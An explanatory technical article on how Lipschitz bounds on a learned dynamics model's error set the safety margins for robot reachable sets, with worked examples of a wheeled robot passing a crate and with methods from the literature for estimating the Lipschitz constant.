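# Lipschitz Bounds on Learned Model Error and the Safety Margins They Require for Robot Reachable Sets

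## Why does a robot that plans with a learned model need a safety margin?

In robot motion planning, a safety margin is extra distance that a planned path keeps from obstacles because the robot will not follow the path exactly. Some of the deviation comes from wind and noisy sensors, and some comes from errors in the motion model that the planner uses to predict where the robot will go. Engineers often fit such models to recorded data, commonly with neural networks, because friction, slip and flexing are hard to write down as equations. A fitted model tends to be accurate near its data and can be badly wrong elsewhere. An engineer can compute how large the margin has to be if the model's error has a known Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the error can change from one place to another.

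A round robot 0.6 m across has to drive past a crate that stands 1 m from a wall. The shortest route to its goal runs through the gap.

### The robot, its model and its plan

The state of the robot is the list of numbers that fixes its situation at one moment: here two position coordinates and a heading angle. The control is the command to the motors, here a forward speed and a turn rate. Time advances in steps of, say, a tenth of a second, and the discrete-time dynamics are the rule that turns the present state and control into the next state:

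x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k)

where x_k is the state at step k and u_k the control. Nobody knows f exactly. Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, assume only that it is deterministic, so that the same state and control always lead to the same next state. What the engineer has is a log of past drives, each entry holding a state, a control and the state that followed. A learned model g is a function fitted to that log, and the model error is the difference f − g.

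To plan, the program picks a sequence of controls and runs it through the model. It starts from the robot's present state, z_0 = x_0, and repeatedly applies z_{k+1} = g(z_k, u_k). The resulting states z_0, z_1, z_2, ... form the nominal trajectory. The program changes the controls until this trajectory clears the crate and ends at the goal.

The robot can then execute the plan in open loop or closed loop. In open loop, it applies the planned controls in order without adjusting them. In closed loop, it measures its state along the way and corrects the controls. Safety is harder to ensure in open loop, because a robot that starts to drift towards the crate won't correct its course.

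### Why a best guess is not enough

The nominal trajectory is a best guess of the robot's position at each moment, but safety depends on every position the robot might actually occupy. These possibilities form the reachable set, which contains all the states the robot could be in at a particular time, given its possible starting states, controls and disturbances. In *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, Althoff, Frehse and Girard treat computing this set as a basic problem of formal verification, the branch of engineering that proves properties of a system instead of checking them with sample tests.

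No one can compute the reachable set exactly when f is unknown, and doing so usually takes a lot of computation even when f is known. Analysts therefore compute an over-approximation, which is a set that contains the whole reachable set and possibly more. *Online Data-Driven Safety Certification for Systems Subject to Unknown Disturbances* (2023) gives two checks on the over-approximation. The robot is safe if the over-approximation never overlaps the unsafe region. The robot is certain to reach the goal region if, at some step, the over-approximation lies entirely inside it.

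A reachable set should err on the large side because leaving out a reachable state is more dangerous than including an extra one. If the set leaves out a state in which the robot hits the crate, the check may pass a plan that ends in a collision. Extra states can only cause false alarms, in which the analysis wrongly concludes that a safe system is unsafe because the set includes bad states that the system never reaches, as *Safe & Robust Reachability Analysis of Hybrid Systems* (2017) explains. False alarms waste time and make the robot miss usable routes. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), on autonomous vehicles, describes an algorithm that removes as many false alarms as it can by computing tighter sets until its time budget runs out. Tightness matters even more when each set is the starting point for the next, because the excess tends to accumulate.

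### Distances, slopes and sums of sets

A norm measures the length of a list of numbers. The usual one is the straight-line length,

‖v‖ = √(v_1² + … + v_n²),

so ‖x − z‖ is the distance between two states. When a state mixes metres and radians this distance mixes them too, and a heading error of 0.1 radian counts as much as a position error of 0.1 m unless someone rescales the units.

A ball is the set of all points within a given distance r of a centre c:

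B_r(c) = {x : ‖x − c‖ ≤ r}.

A Lipschitz constant limits how steeply a function can change. A number L is a Lipschitz constant of a function h if, for every pair of inputs a and b,

‖h(a) − h(b)‖ ≤ L ‖a − b‖.

As a one-dimensional example, let h be the height of a road whose slope never exceeds 10%, so L = 0.1. If the road is 2.0 m high at the 10 m mark, its height at the 13 m mark must be between 1.7 m and 2.3 m. Similarly, one measurement of the model error and a limit on how fast that error changes give a bound on the error at states the robot has never visited. The constant L depends on the region as well as the function. For h(x) = x², L = 2 works between −1 and 1, but L = 20 is needed between −10 and 10, and no finite L works over the whole line.

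The Minkowski sum of two sets consists of every point that results from adding a point of one to a point of the other:

P ⊕ Q = {p + q : p in P, q in Q}.

Planners have long used this operation to account for the robot's size. Mount (2026), in *Motion Planning*, shrinks a robot that moves without rotating to a single reference point and grows each obstacle P to P ⊕ (−R), where R is the robot's shape around that point. LaValle (2020), in *Explicitly Modeling C_obs*, gives a one-dimensional example. A robot covers the interval from −1 to 2 around its reference point, and an obstacle covers 0 to 4. Flipping the robot about its reference point gives −2 to 1, and adding that to the obstacle gives −2 to 5, which is exactly the set of reference point positions at which the robot and obstacle touch or overlap. Flipping a round robot changes nothing, so each obstacle simply grows by the robot's radius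 in every direction.

### Putting a margin to use

The margin m_k is an upper bound on the distance between the true state and the nominal state z_k at step k, so the ball of radius m_k around z_k over-approximates the reachable set at that step. The planner inflates every obstacle O by the margin, to O ⊕ B_{m_k}(0), and shrinks the goal region to the points whose whole ball of radius m_k fits inside it. It then plans as if the model were exact.

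The proof takes two lines. Suppose the true state x_k were inside the obstacle. The nominal state z_k equals x_k plus a vector no longer than m_k, so z_k would lie in the inflated obstacle, which the planner has ruled out. The goal works the same way: if the whole ball around the last nominal state lies in the goal region, so does the true state. Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026), in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, prove this for open-loop control sequences, with one radius for all steps, and point out that any planner able to respect the tightened constraints will do. *Goal-Reaching Trajectory Design Near Danger with Piecewise Affine Reach-avoid Computation* (2024) applies the same two operations to tracking error, the gap between a planned path and the path a controlled robot drives. *Bridging the Gap Between Safety and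 Real-Time Performance in Receding-Horizon Trajectory Design* (2018) does the bookkeeping on the other side, adding the tracking error to the robot's reachable set. (The vocabulary needs some care. Knuth and colleagues use "Minkowski difference" for the shrinking operation, while LaValle uses it for the set of all pairwise differences, which is larger than either set.)

The gap between the crate and the wall is 1 m wide and the robot's radius is 0.3 m, so the robot's centre has a corridor of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 m to pass through. The safety margin narrows this corridor from both sides.

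| Margin | Corridor left for the robot's centre | Result |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.4 m | open, but with no allowance for model error |
| 0.1 m | 0.2 m | open |
| 0.2 m | 0 m | a single line, useless in practice |
| 0.3 m | −0.2 m | closed |

With a 0.3 m margin, the planner has to send the robot round the other side of the crate or report that it has no plan, even though the robot might well have driven through without a collision. The 0.1 m margin also makes planning harder, because it narrows the gap. Many planners sample random positions, and Mount notes that these do worst in narrow passages. When such a planner finds nothing, it is unclear whether no path exists or it took too few samples.

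Natraj and colleagues measured how a safety margin affects both collisions and the planner's ability to find a plan. They simulated a quadrotor flying among five round obstacles, with a neural network as its model and random disturbances in flight. They used trial runs to size the margin so that it would hold with a chosen probability. About 55% of plans reached the goal without a collision when there was no margin, compared with about 80% when the margin was set to the 30% level and 100% at the 90% level. These rates cover only the problems for which the planner found a plan inside the tightened constraints. The share of such problems fell as the margin grew, though it stayed high in this test.

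### Why low average error does not settle it

Training a better model does not remove the need for a safety margin, even if the model's average error on held-out test data is only 2 mm per step and the robot is moving through a 0.4 m corridor.

The average error does not show where the model is wrong. Suppose 1% of the test data comes from a slippery patch beside the crate, where the model is off by 50 mm, and the error everywhere else is 1.5 mm. The average is still about 2 mm. But the planner searches for the best predicted outcome rather than drawing states at random from the test data. If the model predicts full grip on the slippery patch, the plan with the best predicted outcome may be a tight, fast turn across it. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2021), in *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning*, write that a planner "can and will exploit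 errors in the learned dynamics". *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) calls the planner "an adversarial consumer of its own model".

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) found that searching longer with a learned model can produce worse plans. Their planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, samples again around those, and repeats. They ran the plan in a simulator after every round. On a task of getting past a wall to a goal, success peaked at 0.56 after 11 rounds, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60, while the predicted cost kept dropping. Some of the sequences that the model rates as cheap really are, but others owe their rating to a model error, and a longer search turns up more of these errors. The predicted cost separated failures from successes barely better than chance. Restricting the actions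 to the range in the training data helped on this task, but on another, moving a cube with a robot arm, it did not reduce the share of solved problems that the planner failed after further search.

The wall task is a bad case, partly because some position labels in its training data were wrong. In six of the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tried, the final plan failed on at most 8% of the problems an earlier plan had solved, so exploitation of model errors is common but not universal. It can also be crude, as in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), where a model predicted that a cube would attach to a robot arm whose grasp had missed it, and the planner used such grasps.

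*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one way of acting above another when the true ranking is the reverse. The paper proves that, in systems with finitely many states and actions, every imperfect model is exploitable over any sufficiently rich set of behaviours, except in degenerate cases or when the model happens to preserve the entire ranking. The theorem does not imply that the reversals are large, and the paper shows that they cannot be large over short horizons.

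Errors also add up along a path. If 2 mm errors all point the same way for 100 steps (ten seconds of driving), the robot ends up 0.2 m off course, which is the largest margin the gap allows. The total error can even exceed this sum. *SkyJEPA* (2026), on learned models for flying quadrotors, explains that this happens because each prediction is the input to the next, so after the first step the model is working from a state that is already shifted.

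A model with larger one-step error can still produce better plans. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) tested three models of a point agent in two rooms, whose one-step errors differed by up to a factor of seven. For nearby goals, the more accurate models planned better. For distant goals, the two most accurate models left the agent farther from the goal than random actions did, and the least accurate planned best by a wide margin. These results come from only three models, each trained once, but *Beyond One-Step Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar pattern in four environments. In all four, a model with roughly 1.5 to 2.2 times the one-step error of the other model reached the goal more often.

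Most of these experiments use models that predict image features, not metres, so they don't give a figure for the wheeled robot's margin. They do show that the margin should be based on the worst-case model error over every state the plan might visit, rather than the average error over tested states. A buffer picked by hand does not provide that worst-case figure. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, Younger (2026) has a simulated robot keep a fixed distance from every hazard, but acknowledges that the planner enforces safety in the learned model, not in the environment.

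Getting a margin with a guarantee behind it takes three steps:

1. Bound the error at one step. The aim is a number ε, the one-step error bound, that the model error never exceeds. Chou and colleagues warn that a single bound over the whole space would be useless, because large errors far from the data would make the margins enormous and planning impossible. The bound therefore covers only a trusted domain D, a region of states and controls built around the data, and the plan has to stay inside it.
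2. Carry the bound forward. From ε and the steepness of the learned model comes a margin m_k for each step, and with it a tube, the sequence of balls around the nominal trajectory that contains the true one.
3. Check safety. Every ball in the tube has to be clear of obstacles, and the last one has to fit inside the goal.

The last step, checking for collisions, cannot always be done exactly. For a simulated quadrotor, Knuth and colleagues enclosed the vehicle in a sphere and could test exactly whether the sphere hit box-shaped obstacles. They had no exact test for a seven-joint robot arm, so they sampled random joint positions from each ball and checked those for collisions. The arm hit nothing in their runs, but they acknowledge that sampling does not guarantee that the whole ball is free of collisions.

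## How does a Lipschitz constant bound the model's error away from its data?

The log of past drives gives the model error at every state and control the robot has tried. Elsewhere the error is unknown, and the engineer has to bound it using the logged errors and the error's Lipschitz constant.

### The bound at a new point

Write e(x, u) = f(x, u) − g(x, u) for the model error, and let L_e be a Lipschitz constant of e over the trusted domain D. Take a data point (x̄, ū) in D and any other point (x, u) in D. Knuth and colleagues derive the bound by subtracting the known error at the data point and adding it back:

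‖e(x, u)‖ = ‖e(x, u) − e(x̄, ū) + e(x̄, ū)‖

≤ ‖e(x, u) − e(x̄, ū)‖ + ‖e(x̄, ū)‖

≤ L_e ‖(x, u) − (x̄, ū)‖ + ‖e(x̄, ū)‖

The second line uses the triangle inequality, by which a sum of two vectors is never longer than their lengths added together. The third line uses the definition of L_e. If L_e is 0.05 and the wheeled robot is 0.1 away from a log entry where the model was off by 3 mm, the model is off by at most 5 + 3 = 8 mm there. The distance is between pairs of state and control, so a familiar place with an unfamiliar command counts as far from the data.

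The inequality holds for every data point at once, so the planner can use whichever point gives the smallest value. This is the tighter form that Chou and colleagues use:

‖e(x, u)‖ ≤ min over i of { L_e ‖(x, u) − (x_i, u_i)‖ + ‖e(x_i, u_i)‖ }

A more distant data point can give a tighter bound than the nearest one. With L_e = 0.2, a point 0.1 away with an error of 0.05 gives a bound of 0.07, while a point 0.2 away with an error of 0.01 gives 0.05.

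Keeping the sign of the error can tighten the bound further. Suppose the model's forward error is +20 mm at one data point and −20 mm at another 0.2 m away, and L_e is again 0.2. Halfway between them, the formula above allows an error of 40 mm. But the error can fall by at most 20 mm from the first point and rise by at most 20 mm from the second, so it must be zero there. Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023), in *Lipschitz Interpolation*, study upper and lower limits of this kind for a function with a single output. They cite a proof by Milanese and Novara that the limits are the exact extremes among all functions that fit the data and satisfy the Lipschitz constant, so the data and L_e alone cannot give a tighter bound on one component of the error.

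### One number for the whole trusted domain

The later calculations are simpler with a single number ε that covers all of D. The dispersion b is the largest distance from any point of D to its nearest data point:

b = max over (x, u) in D of min over i of ‖(x, u) − (x_i, u_i)‖

Let e_T be the largest error at any data point in D. Every point of D has a data point within b, and the error there is at most e_T, so

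ε = L_e b + e_T

bounds the error everywhere in D.

Knuth and colleagues illustrate this with a system whose state is one number and which has no control. The learned model is a straight line, and D is the interval from −1 to 2. The dispersion is 0.3633, L_e is 0.1919 and the largest training error is 0.1161, which gives

ε = 0.1919 × 0.3633 + 0.1161 ≈ 0.186.

Over 60% of this is training error. More data would shrink the 0.07 that comes from distance, but only a better fit would reduce the rest.

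The uniform bound is loose because it pairs the worst distance with the worst training error, even if they occur in different parts of D. This looseness can keep a planner from finding a plan. For a simulated quadrotor, Chou and colleagues found no plan in any of 65 trials when they applied the largest training error across the whole domain, but found one in every trial when they used the minimum over data points. The uniform bound is even more conservative, because it adds L_e b to that largest error.

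Dropping the distance term and using only the largest training error is also unsafe. When Chou and colleagues did this for a simulated rope, the rope violated the resulting bound in 6 of 10 trials.

### Why the constant has to be the error's own

An engineer might prefer to use a Lipschitz constant of f, since physical limits on speed and acceleration say something about how fast the motion can change. Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025), in *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, write down the result. If f and the model share the constant L_f, and measurement noise never exceeds ε_max, the error at a new point is at most

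2 L_f × (distance to the nearest data point) + ε_max.

They call this bound trivial. The factor of 2 covers the case where f rises as steeply as it can while the model falls just as steeply, which doesn't happen when the model fits well.

For a robot, the trivial bound is nearly useless because the next state is the current state plus a small change. Two stationary robots 0.1 m apart are still 0.1 m apart a tenth of a second later, so L_f is at least 1. A point 0.1 m from the data then gets an error allowance of at least 0.2 m after one step, which uses up all the margin that the gap beside the crate permits.

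A good model, like the true dynamics, gives the next state as the present state plus a small change, so the present state cancels in f − g. Knuth and colleagues build this structure into their quadrotor model and train the network only on how the controls move the vehicle. They estimate L_e at about 0.22, so their bound grows with distance at roughly a ninth of the trivial rate.

A small error does not guarantee a small L_e. An error that never exceeds 1 mm but swings from one extreme to the other every 3 mm has a Lipschitz constant of about 1. Chou and colleagues therefore train their models to minimise both the mean squared error and the steepest change in error between any two points in the training batch. Knuth and colleagues found that minimising the mean squared error was enough to bring L_e below 1 in their experiments.

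### Building the trusted domain

Knuth and colleagues first discard data points where the model's error is unusually large. They keep the points whose error is at most μ + aσ, where μ is the mean training error, σ is its standard deviation, and a is between 3 and 8 in their experiments.

The wheeled robot's log has errors of 50 mm on the slippery patch and 1.5 mm elsewhere, so μ is about 2.0 mm and σ is about 4.8 mm. With a = 3, the cut-off is about 16 mm, which removes every entry from the patch and leaves a largest error of 1.5 mm. Discarding these entries is legitimate because the plan must then also avoid the places where the discarded points were.

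The trusted domain is the union of balls of radius r around the points that remain:

D = union of B_r(x̄, ū) over all kept data points.

A discarded point can still lie inside the ball around a kept point, for instance at the edge of the slippery patch. L_e must then account for the steep rise in error there, because it has to hold across the whole ball.

Choosing r is circular because the error bound ε depends on D, and D has to be large enough for ε. A larger D can contain steeper changes in the error, which affects L_e and therefore ε. The robot can land up to ε from where the model predicts, and the bound holds only inside D. The plan therefore has to stay at least ε inside the edge of D even if feedback corrects the robot after every step, and farther inside if the plan is open-loop.

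Knuth and colleagues resolve the circularity by growing r:

1. Set r to the cut-off μ + aσ.
2. Build D, estimate L_e over it from separate samples, and compute ε.
3. If L_e is 1 or more, report failure.
4. If r is greater than ε, accept r and D.
5. Otherwise set r to ε plus a small constant, and go back to the second step.

As an invented example, suppose a cut-off and largest training error of 0.04, a dispersion equal to r, and a small constant of 0.002.

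| Round | r | L_e over that domain | ε | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0400 | 0.25 | 0.0500 | r too small |
| 2 | 0.0520 | 0.26 | 0.0535 | r too small |
| 3 | 0.0555 | 0.26 | 0.0544 | accept |

The search can succeed because ε grows more slowly than r. No point of D is farther than r from a kept data point, so ε is at most L_e r + e_T. This is less than r when

r > e_T / (1 − L_e), with L_e < 1.

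In the example the threshold is 0.04 / 0.74 ≈ 0.054. Without the small constant, r would creep towards 0.054 and never pass it.

Meeting this condition also means the planner's check takes little computation. If a planned state and control lie within r − ε of a single data point, the ball of radius ε around them fits inside that data point's ball, and so inside D. If L_e is 1 or more, ε is still a valid bound, but the planner may have to show that several balls jointly cover the ball of radius ε, which is difficult in general.

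The smallest acceptable r may not be the most useful. If r is too small, D splits into separate pieces and no plan can cross between them. If r is too large, D includes places where the model is poor, and L_e rises. Chou and colleagues start from the smallest r that links all the data into one network, where two points are linked if they lie within r of each other. They then try larger values and keep the one that leaves the most room for the robot to stray from its plan. This gave r = 1.0 for their quadrotor and 0.5 for the rope.

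### How much data it takes

Balls of radius b around the N data points have to cover D, so their combined volume must be at least that of D. In n dimensions the volume of a ball is proportional to bⁿ, and therefore

N ≥ volume of D / (V_n bⁿ),

where V_n is the volume of a ball of radius 1. Halving the dispersion takes at least 2ⁿ times as many points.

The wheeled robot has three state coordinates and two controls, so n is 5. Suppose D covers a 2 m by 2 m area around the crate, all headings, speeds from 0 to 1 m/s and turn rates from −1 to 1 radian per second. A dispersion of 0.1 then requires at least 950,000 log entries, or about 26 hours of driving at ten entries a second. A dispersion of 0.05 requires about 35 days of driving at the same rate. Fitting the trusted domain to the task can reduce this time considerably. If the plan only needs headings within 0.3 radians of the direction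 straight through the gap, a dispersion of 0.1 requires about two and a half hours instead of 26.

Knuth and colleagues trained their quadrotor model on 9 million points in 12 dimensions, six for the state and six for the controls. A regular grid with that many points would have only about four along each axis. No arrangement of 9 million points in the box they drew the data from can bring the dispersion below about 0.32. If D filled the box, distance alone would contribute at least 0.07 to ε at their estimated L_e. Their reported ε is 0.134.

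The table makes the same conversion for other systems from the two papers.

| System | State and control dimensions | Training points | Equivalent grid points per axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 6 | 50,000 | 6.1 |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 8 | 245,000 | 4.7 |
| Quadrotor with six controls | 12 | 9,000,000 | 3.8 |
| Seven-joint arm, obstacle task | 14 | 15,266 | 2.0 |
| Ten-link rope | 24 | 41,000 | 1.6 |

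Even a grid with two points per axis would need nearly 17 million points for the rope. Chou and colleagues instead recorded three demonstrations and added small random variations around them. The trusted domain is therefore a narrow region around these motions, and the planner has to stay close to them.

Huang and colleagues prove that, with N samples in n dimensions and uniformly distributed noise, the worst-case bounds from Lipschitz interpolation converge to the true function at a rate of at least (log N / N)^(1/(n+1)). In 12 dimensions, halving the error at that rate takes about 8,000 (2¹³) times as much data, ignoring the logarithm. The exponent matches the best achievable one in closely related problems, so the exponential growth in the data needed doesn't come from an inefficient formula.

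Stronger assumptions reduce the amount of data needed. If the floor were the same everywhere, with no slippery patch, the wheeled robot's error would depend only on heading, speed and turn rate, not on position. Then 3,000 log entries, or five minutes of driving, could be enough for a dispersion of 0.1, but someone would have to be sure that the floor is uniform.

Smoothness also helps, because the error bound for a smooth function shrinks faster as the data points get closer together. Ataei and colleagues build networks that end in splines, which are curves made of polynomial pieces joined at chosen data points. In the simplest case, straight lines connect points a distance h apart on a function of one variable. If M limits how fast the function's slope changes, the error between the points is at most M h² / 8. Halving the spacing cuts this bound to a quarter but only halves a Lipschitz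 bound. If the same rule held in 12 dimensions, halving the error bound would take 64 times the data instead of 4,096 times.

Ataei and colleagues state that their safety condition still depends on the assumed error bound and Lipschitz constant being valid, and the engineer has to supply both. In a simulation where one agent steers around others, their method reduced the average collision rate from 1.8% to 1.1%.

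### Noise

The derivation assumes that the true dynamics are deterministic and that the log records every state exactly. Suppose each recorded position can be off by 2 mm. Two log entries with inputs 1 mm apart can then have outputs that differ by 4 mm because of recording error alone, which looks like a slope of 4. If the inputs are 0.1 mm apart, the apparent slope is 40. Collecting more data makes this worse, because more pairs lie close together.

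Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2022) ran into this problem in all three systems they tested in *Statistical Safety and Robustness Guarantees for Feedback Motion Planning*: a simulated quadrotor with random disturbances, a real quadrotor and a real wheeled robot. Each time, the distribution they fitted to the largest slopes had no upper limit, so the estimated L_e was infinite and no plan was feasible.

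The bound itself can survive noise if L_e comes from somewhere other than raw slopes. Huang and colleagues describe a version of the upper and lower limits that widens each by the largest possible noise, n̄. In the same way, if noise affects only the log, the model error at a new point is at most

L_e × distance + recorded error + n̄.

If the noise affects the motion itself, as gusts of wind do, the bound on the next state must include 2n̄. The noise may have hidden part of the model error when the robot collected the data, and it will push the robot again when the robot carries out the plan.

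In the 2022 work, Knuth and colleagues abandon the Lipschitz constant of the error. They train a second neural network, w(x, u), to predict the largest deviation in each component of the state. They then use separate samples to estimate how far the true deviation can exceed this prediction, and add that amount, φ, everywhere:

|true change − predicted change| ≤ w(x, u) + φ, for each component.

For the real quadrotor, 10,800 validation points gave a φ of 0.0178 at 99% confidence. The method still needs bounded noise and samples that represent the whole trusted domain, because no formula extends the bound to places the samples missed. But it can respond to local conditions. When the wheeled robot's test area included a patch of artificial rough terrain, w grew large over the patch and the planner avoided it.

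Sangeerth, Ghosh and Jagtap (2026), in *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems*, keep L_e and obtain it from noisy data. They fit a Gaussian process, a model that gives each prediction a standard deviation, which grows away from the data. For component i of the error they prove

|e_i(x)| ≤ η_i ρ_i(x) and |∂e_i/∂x_j| ≤ η_i ρ_ij(x),

where ρ_i is the standard deviation of the prediction, ρ_ij that of its slope along coordinate j, and η_i a factor computed from the data, the noise level and the chosen confidence. Squaring the largest value of each slope bound, adding them up and taking the square root gives L_e. Because the Gaussian process averages over noise instead of dividing by tiny distances, L_e stays finite.

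The factor η_i includes a number B_i that limits how irregular f can be. The engineer has to know B_i beforehand, so the method replaces an assumption about slopes with one about smoothness. Sangeerth and colleagues also assume that they know exactly how the controls act, so the unknown part depends only on the state. Both of their test systems are simulated.

A slope bound also has to hold along the whole straight line between two points to limit how much a function can differ between them. Sangeerth and colleagues therefore compute it over a convex region, which contains every such line. A union of balls is usually not convex, so an engineer who gets L_e from slopes would also have to bound the slope in the gaps between the balls before taking the minimum over all data points.

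### Contact and other jumps

Contact can make f jump. Suppose the state includes velocity and the robot rolls towards the wall at 1 m/s. If it starts just close enough to hit the wall within the next step, it may rebound at 0.5 m/s. If it starts 1 mm farther back, it is still rolling forwards at the end of the step. The next velocities then differ by 1.5 m/s for a 1 mm difference in position, and the slope grows without limit as the two starting positions are brought closer together. A continuous model can't cancel this jump, however much it is trained, so no finite L_e exists.

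A jump is harder to notice than noise because noise disturbs every pair of nearby log entries, while a jump affects only pairs on either side of it. If the log contains no such close pair, the estimate of L_e looks reasonable, but the bound is wrong where the robot makes contact. The safest remedy is to exclude contact from the trusted domain. That suits a robot that only has to avoid the wall, but it rules out tasks that require contact, such as pushing a box or walking.

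Some functions are continuous but infinitely steep at a point, as the square root of x is at zero. Huang and colleagues cover such cases by replacing the distance in the bound with distance^α, where α is between 0 and 1. With α = ½, halving the bound means cutting the distance to a quarter, so the data requirement grows even faster with dimension. A function with a jump still fails this condition. The newer methods do not cover jumps either, because Sangeerth and colleagues assume that f has two continuous derivatives, and the spline bound of Ataei and colleagues also needs continuous derivatives.

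Recording headings between −180° and 180° can also create a jump in the measured error. A robot that turns from 179° to 181° appears in the log at −179°, so a model that predicts 181° seems to be wrong by 360°. Taking the difference between headings the short way round the circle removes this jump.

### Metres, radians and motor commands

The distance in the bound adds up metres, radians and control values as if they were the same kind of quantity. In the simulated quadrotor of Knuth and colleagues, ε = 0.134 covers three positions and three angles together. This is 13 cm as a position error and 7.7° as an angle error, while the training data extends only 9° either side of level. The bound can therefore be useful for the quadrotor's position even though it barely limits the tilt.

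The bound is valid in any units, provided L_e and the distances use the same ones, but the units affect how tight it is. Suppose the wheeled robot's error changes by 0.1 m per radian of heading and does not depend on position. L_e is then 0.1, and a point 1 m from the data at the same heading gets an allowance of 0.1 m, even though the error there is the same. If the engineer counts each metre as a tenth of a unit, the allowance falls to 0.01 m.

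Several of these methods treat coordinates separately. Huang and colleagues prove that their interpolation converges to the true function for any way of measuring distance between inputs, including those that weight coordinates differently. Sangeerth and colleagues fit a separate length scale for each coordinate. Knuth and colleagues gave the trusted domain for the real quadrotor a radius of 1.5 for states and 0.1 for controls, based on how far validation points typically lay from the training data.

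A badly chosen weight increases L_e but does not invalidate the bound. Suppose the error rises from 1.5 mm to 50 mm over the 0.1 m at the edge of the slippery patch, a slope of about 0.5. If each metre counts as a tenth of a unit, the slope becomes about 5. The bound remains correct only if the estimate of L_e accounts for that steep edge.

Whether L_e is below 1 also depends on units, because the error has the units of the state while the inputs include controls. Recording throttle as a percentage instead of a fraction makes the error's slope along that axis 100 times smaller, which may bring L_e below 1. It also makes throttle distances 100 times larger, so a ball of the same radius r covers a hundredth of the throttle range it did before.

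## How is the Lipschitz constant estimated, and how far can the estimate be trusted?

The error bound depends on the Lipschitz constant L_e, which cannot be computed directly because the error function is unknown. The engineer has to estimate it from the model error measured at sampled points. Overestimating L_e rules out some routes the robot could have used, while underestimating it makes the margin too small, a mistake that later calculations do not detect.

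### The largest slope in the data

The simplest estimate is the largest slope between any two samples. Writing z for a state and control together,

L̂ = max over i ≠ j of ‖e(z_i) − e(z_j)‖ / ‖z_i − z_j‖.

The estimate L̂ can never exceed L_e. By definition, ‖e(z_i) − e(z_j)‖ ≤ L_e ‖z_i − z_j‖ for every pair of points in D. Dividing by the distance shows that every slope, including the largest, is at most L_e. More samples can raise L̂ towards L_e.

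An estimate from samples can fall far below the true Lipschitz constant. *Functions with average smoothness* (2020) points out that a single pair of points can make the constant arbitrarily large even when the function is nearly constant everywhere else. Suppose the error is steep in only 0.1% of the trusted domain and the engineer draws 1,000 uniform samples. The probability that every sample misses the steep part is 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37, and reducing it to 5% takes about 3,000 samples. One sample in the steep part may not be enough, because computing a slope takes two points. The probability that at least two of the 1,000 samples land there is only 0.26.

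A pair with one point inside the steep part and one far outside it understates the slope. Two samples on either side of the slippery patch's edge but 2 m apart differ in error by the full 48.5 mm, but the slope between them is 0.0485 / 2 ≈ 0.024 instead of about 0.5.

Extra dimensions make steep regions much easier to miss. Knuth and colleagues used a million samples to estimate L_e for their quadrotor, which has 12 state and control dimensions. In a 12-dimensional box, a region that spans a fifth of every axis fills only 0.2¹² of the volume, about four parts in a billion. There is a 99.6% chance that a million uniform samples would all miss it.

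Chakrabarty, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation*, prove how fast the largest slope approaches the true constant L of a function with d inputs and one output. With n uniform samples and a small δ, some pair has a slope of at least

(1 − δ) L − C_0 δ

with probability at least 1 − 3 exp(−n κ δ^(2d−1)). Here κ depends on the number of dimensions and C_0 on the function. The large exponent comes from the geometry. A pair shows nearly the full slope only if both points lie close to the steepest place, one uphill and one downhill, inside narrow cones around the steepest direction. A smaller δ makes these cones both shorter and narrower, so their volume shrinks as δ^(2d−1).

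Halving δ therefore takes 2^(2d−1) times as many samples, which is 512 times as many for the wheeled robot's five inputs and about 8.4 million times as many for the quadrotor's twelve. The theorem also assumes that the function has two continuous derivatives and that the samples surround its steepest part. Adding the remaining shortfall to the largest slope would give an upper bound, but an engineer would have to know κ and C_0.

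### Inferring the limit from batches of slopes

Extreme-value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in samples. Wood and Zhang used it in 1996 to estimate Lipschitz constants of functions of one variable. The idea is to collect many maxima and infer from their spread where the upper limit lies. Knuth and colleagues do this for the model error as follows:

1. Draw a batch of N_L independent pairs of points from D, compute the slope of the error between each pair, and keep the largest.
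2. Repeat this for N_S batches, which gives N_S maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. Its upper limit γ, called the location parameter, is the estimate of L_e.
4. Check the fit with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, and report failure if the test rejects it at the 0.05 level.
5. Add an allowance for uncertainty in the fit.

The reverse Weibull distribution gives the probability that a batch maximum is at most w as

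F(w) = exp(−((γ − w)/α)^β) for w < γ, and 1 for w ≥ γ,

where α sets the spread and β the shape. The reason for choosing it is the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem. As the batches grow, the distribution of their maxima, suitably rescaled, can approach only three families if it settles down at all: Gumbel, Fréchet and reverse Weibull. Only the reverse Weibull family has an upper limit, as a finite Lipschitz constant requires.

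A simple case shows how the spread reveals the limit. If slopes are uniformly distributed between 0 and L, the largest of N slopes is at most w with probability

(w/L)^N = (1 − (L − w)/L)^N ≈ exp(−N (L − w)/L).

This is a reverse Weibull distribution with γ = L, α = L/N and β = 1. The maxima fall short of L by L/N on average, and their standard deviation is also about L/N. So if the maxima have a standard deviation of 0.002, L is about 0.002 above their average.

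The allowance in the last step depends on the chosen confidence ρ:

L̂ = γ̂ + Φ⁻¹(ρ) ξ

where γ̂ is the fitted limit, ξ its standard error and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Knuth and colleagues use ρ = 0.975, for which Φ⁻¹(ρ) is 1.96. They report four fits.

| System | State and control dimensions | Samples | Fitted limit γ̂ | Allowance | p-value of the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
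| Two-dimensional test system | 4 | 1,000 | 0.117 | 0.0007 | 0.56 |
| Quadrotor with six controls | 12 | 1,000,000 | 0.205 | 0.011 | 0.43 |
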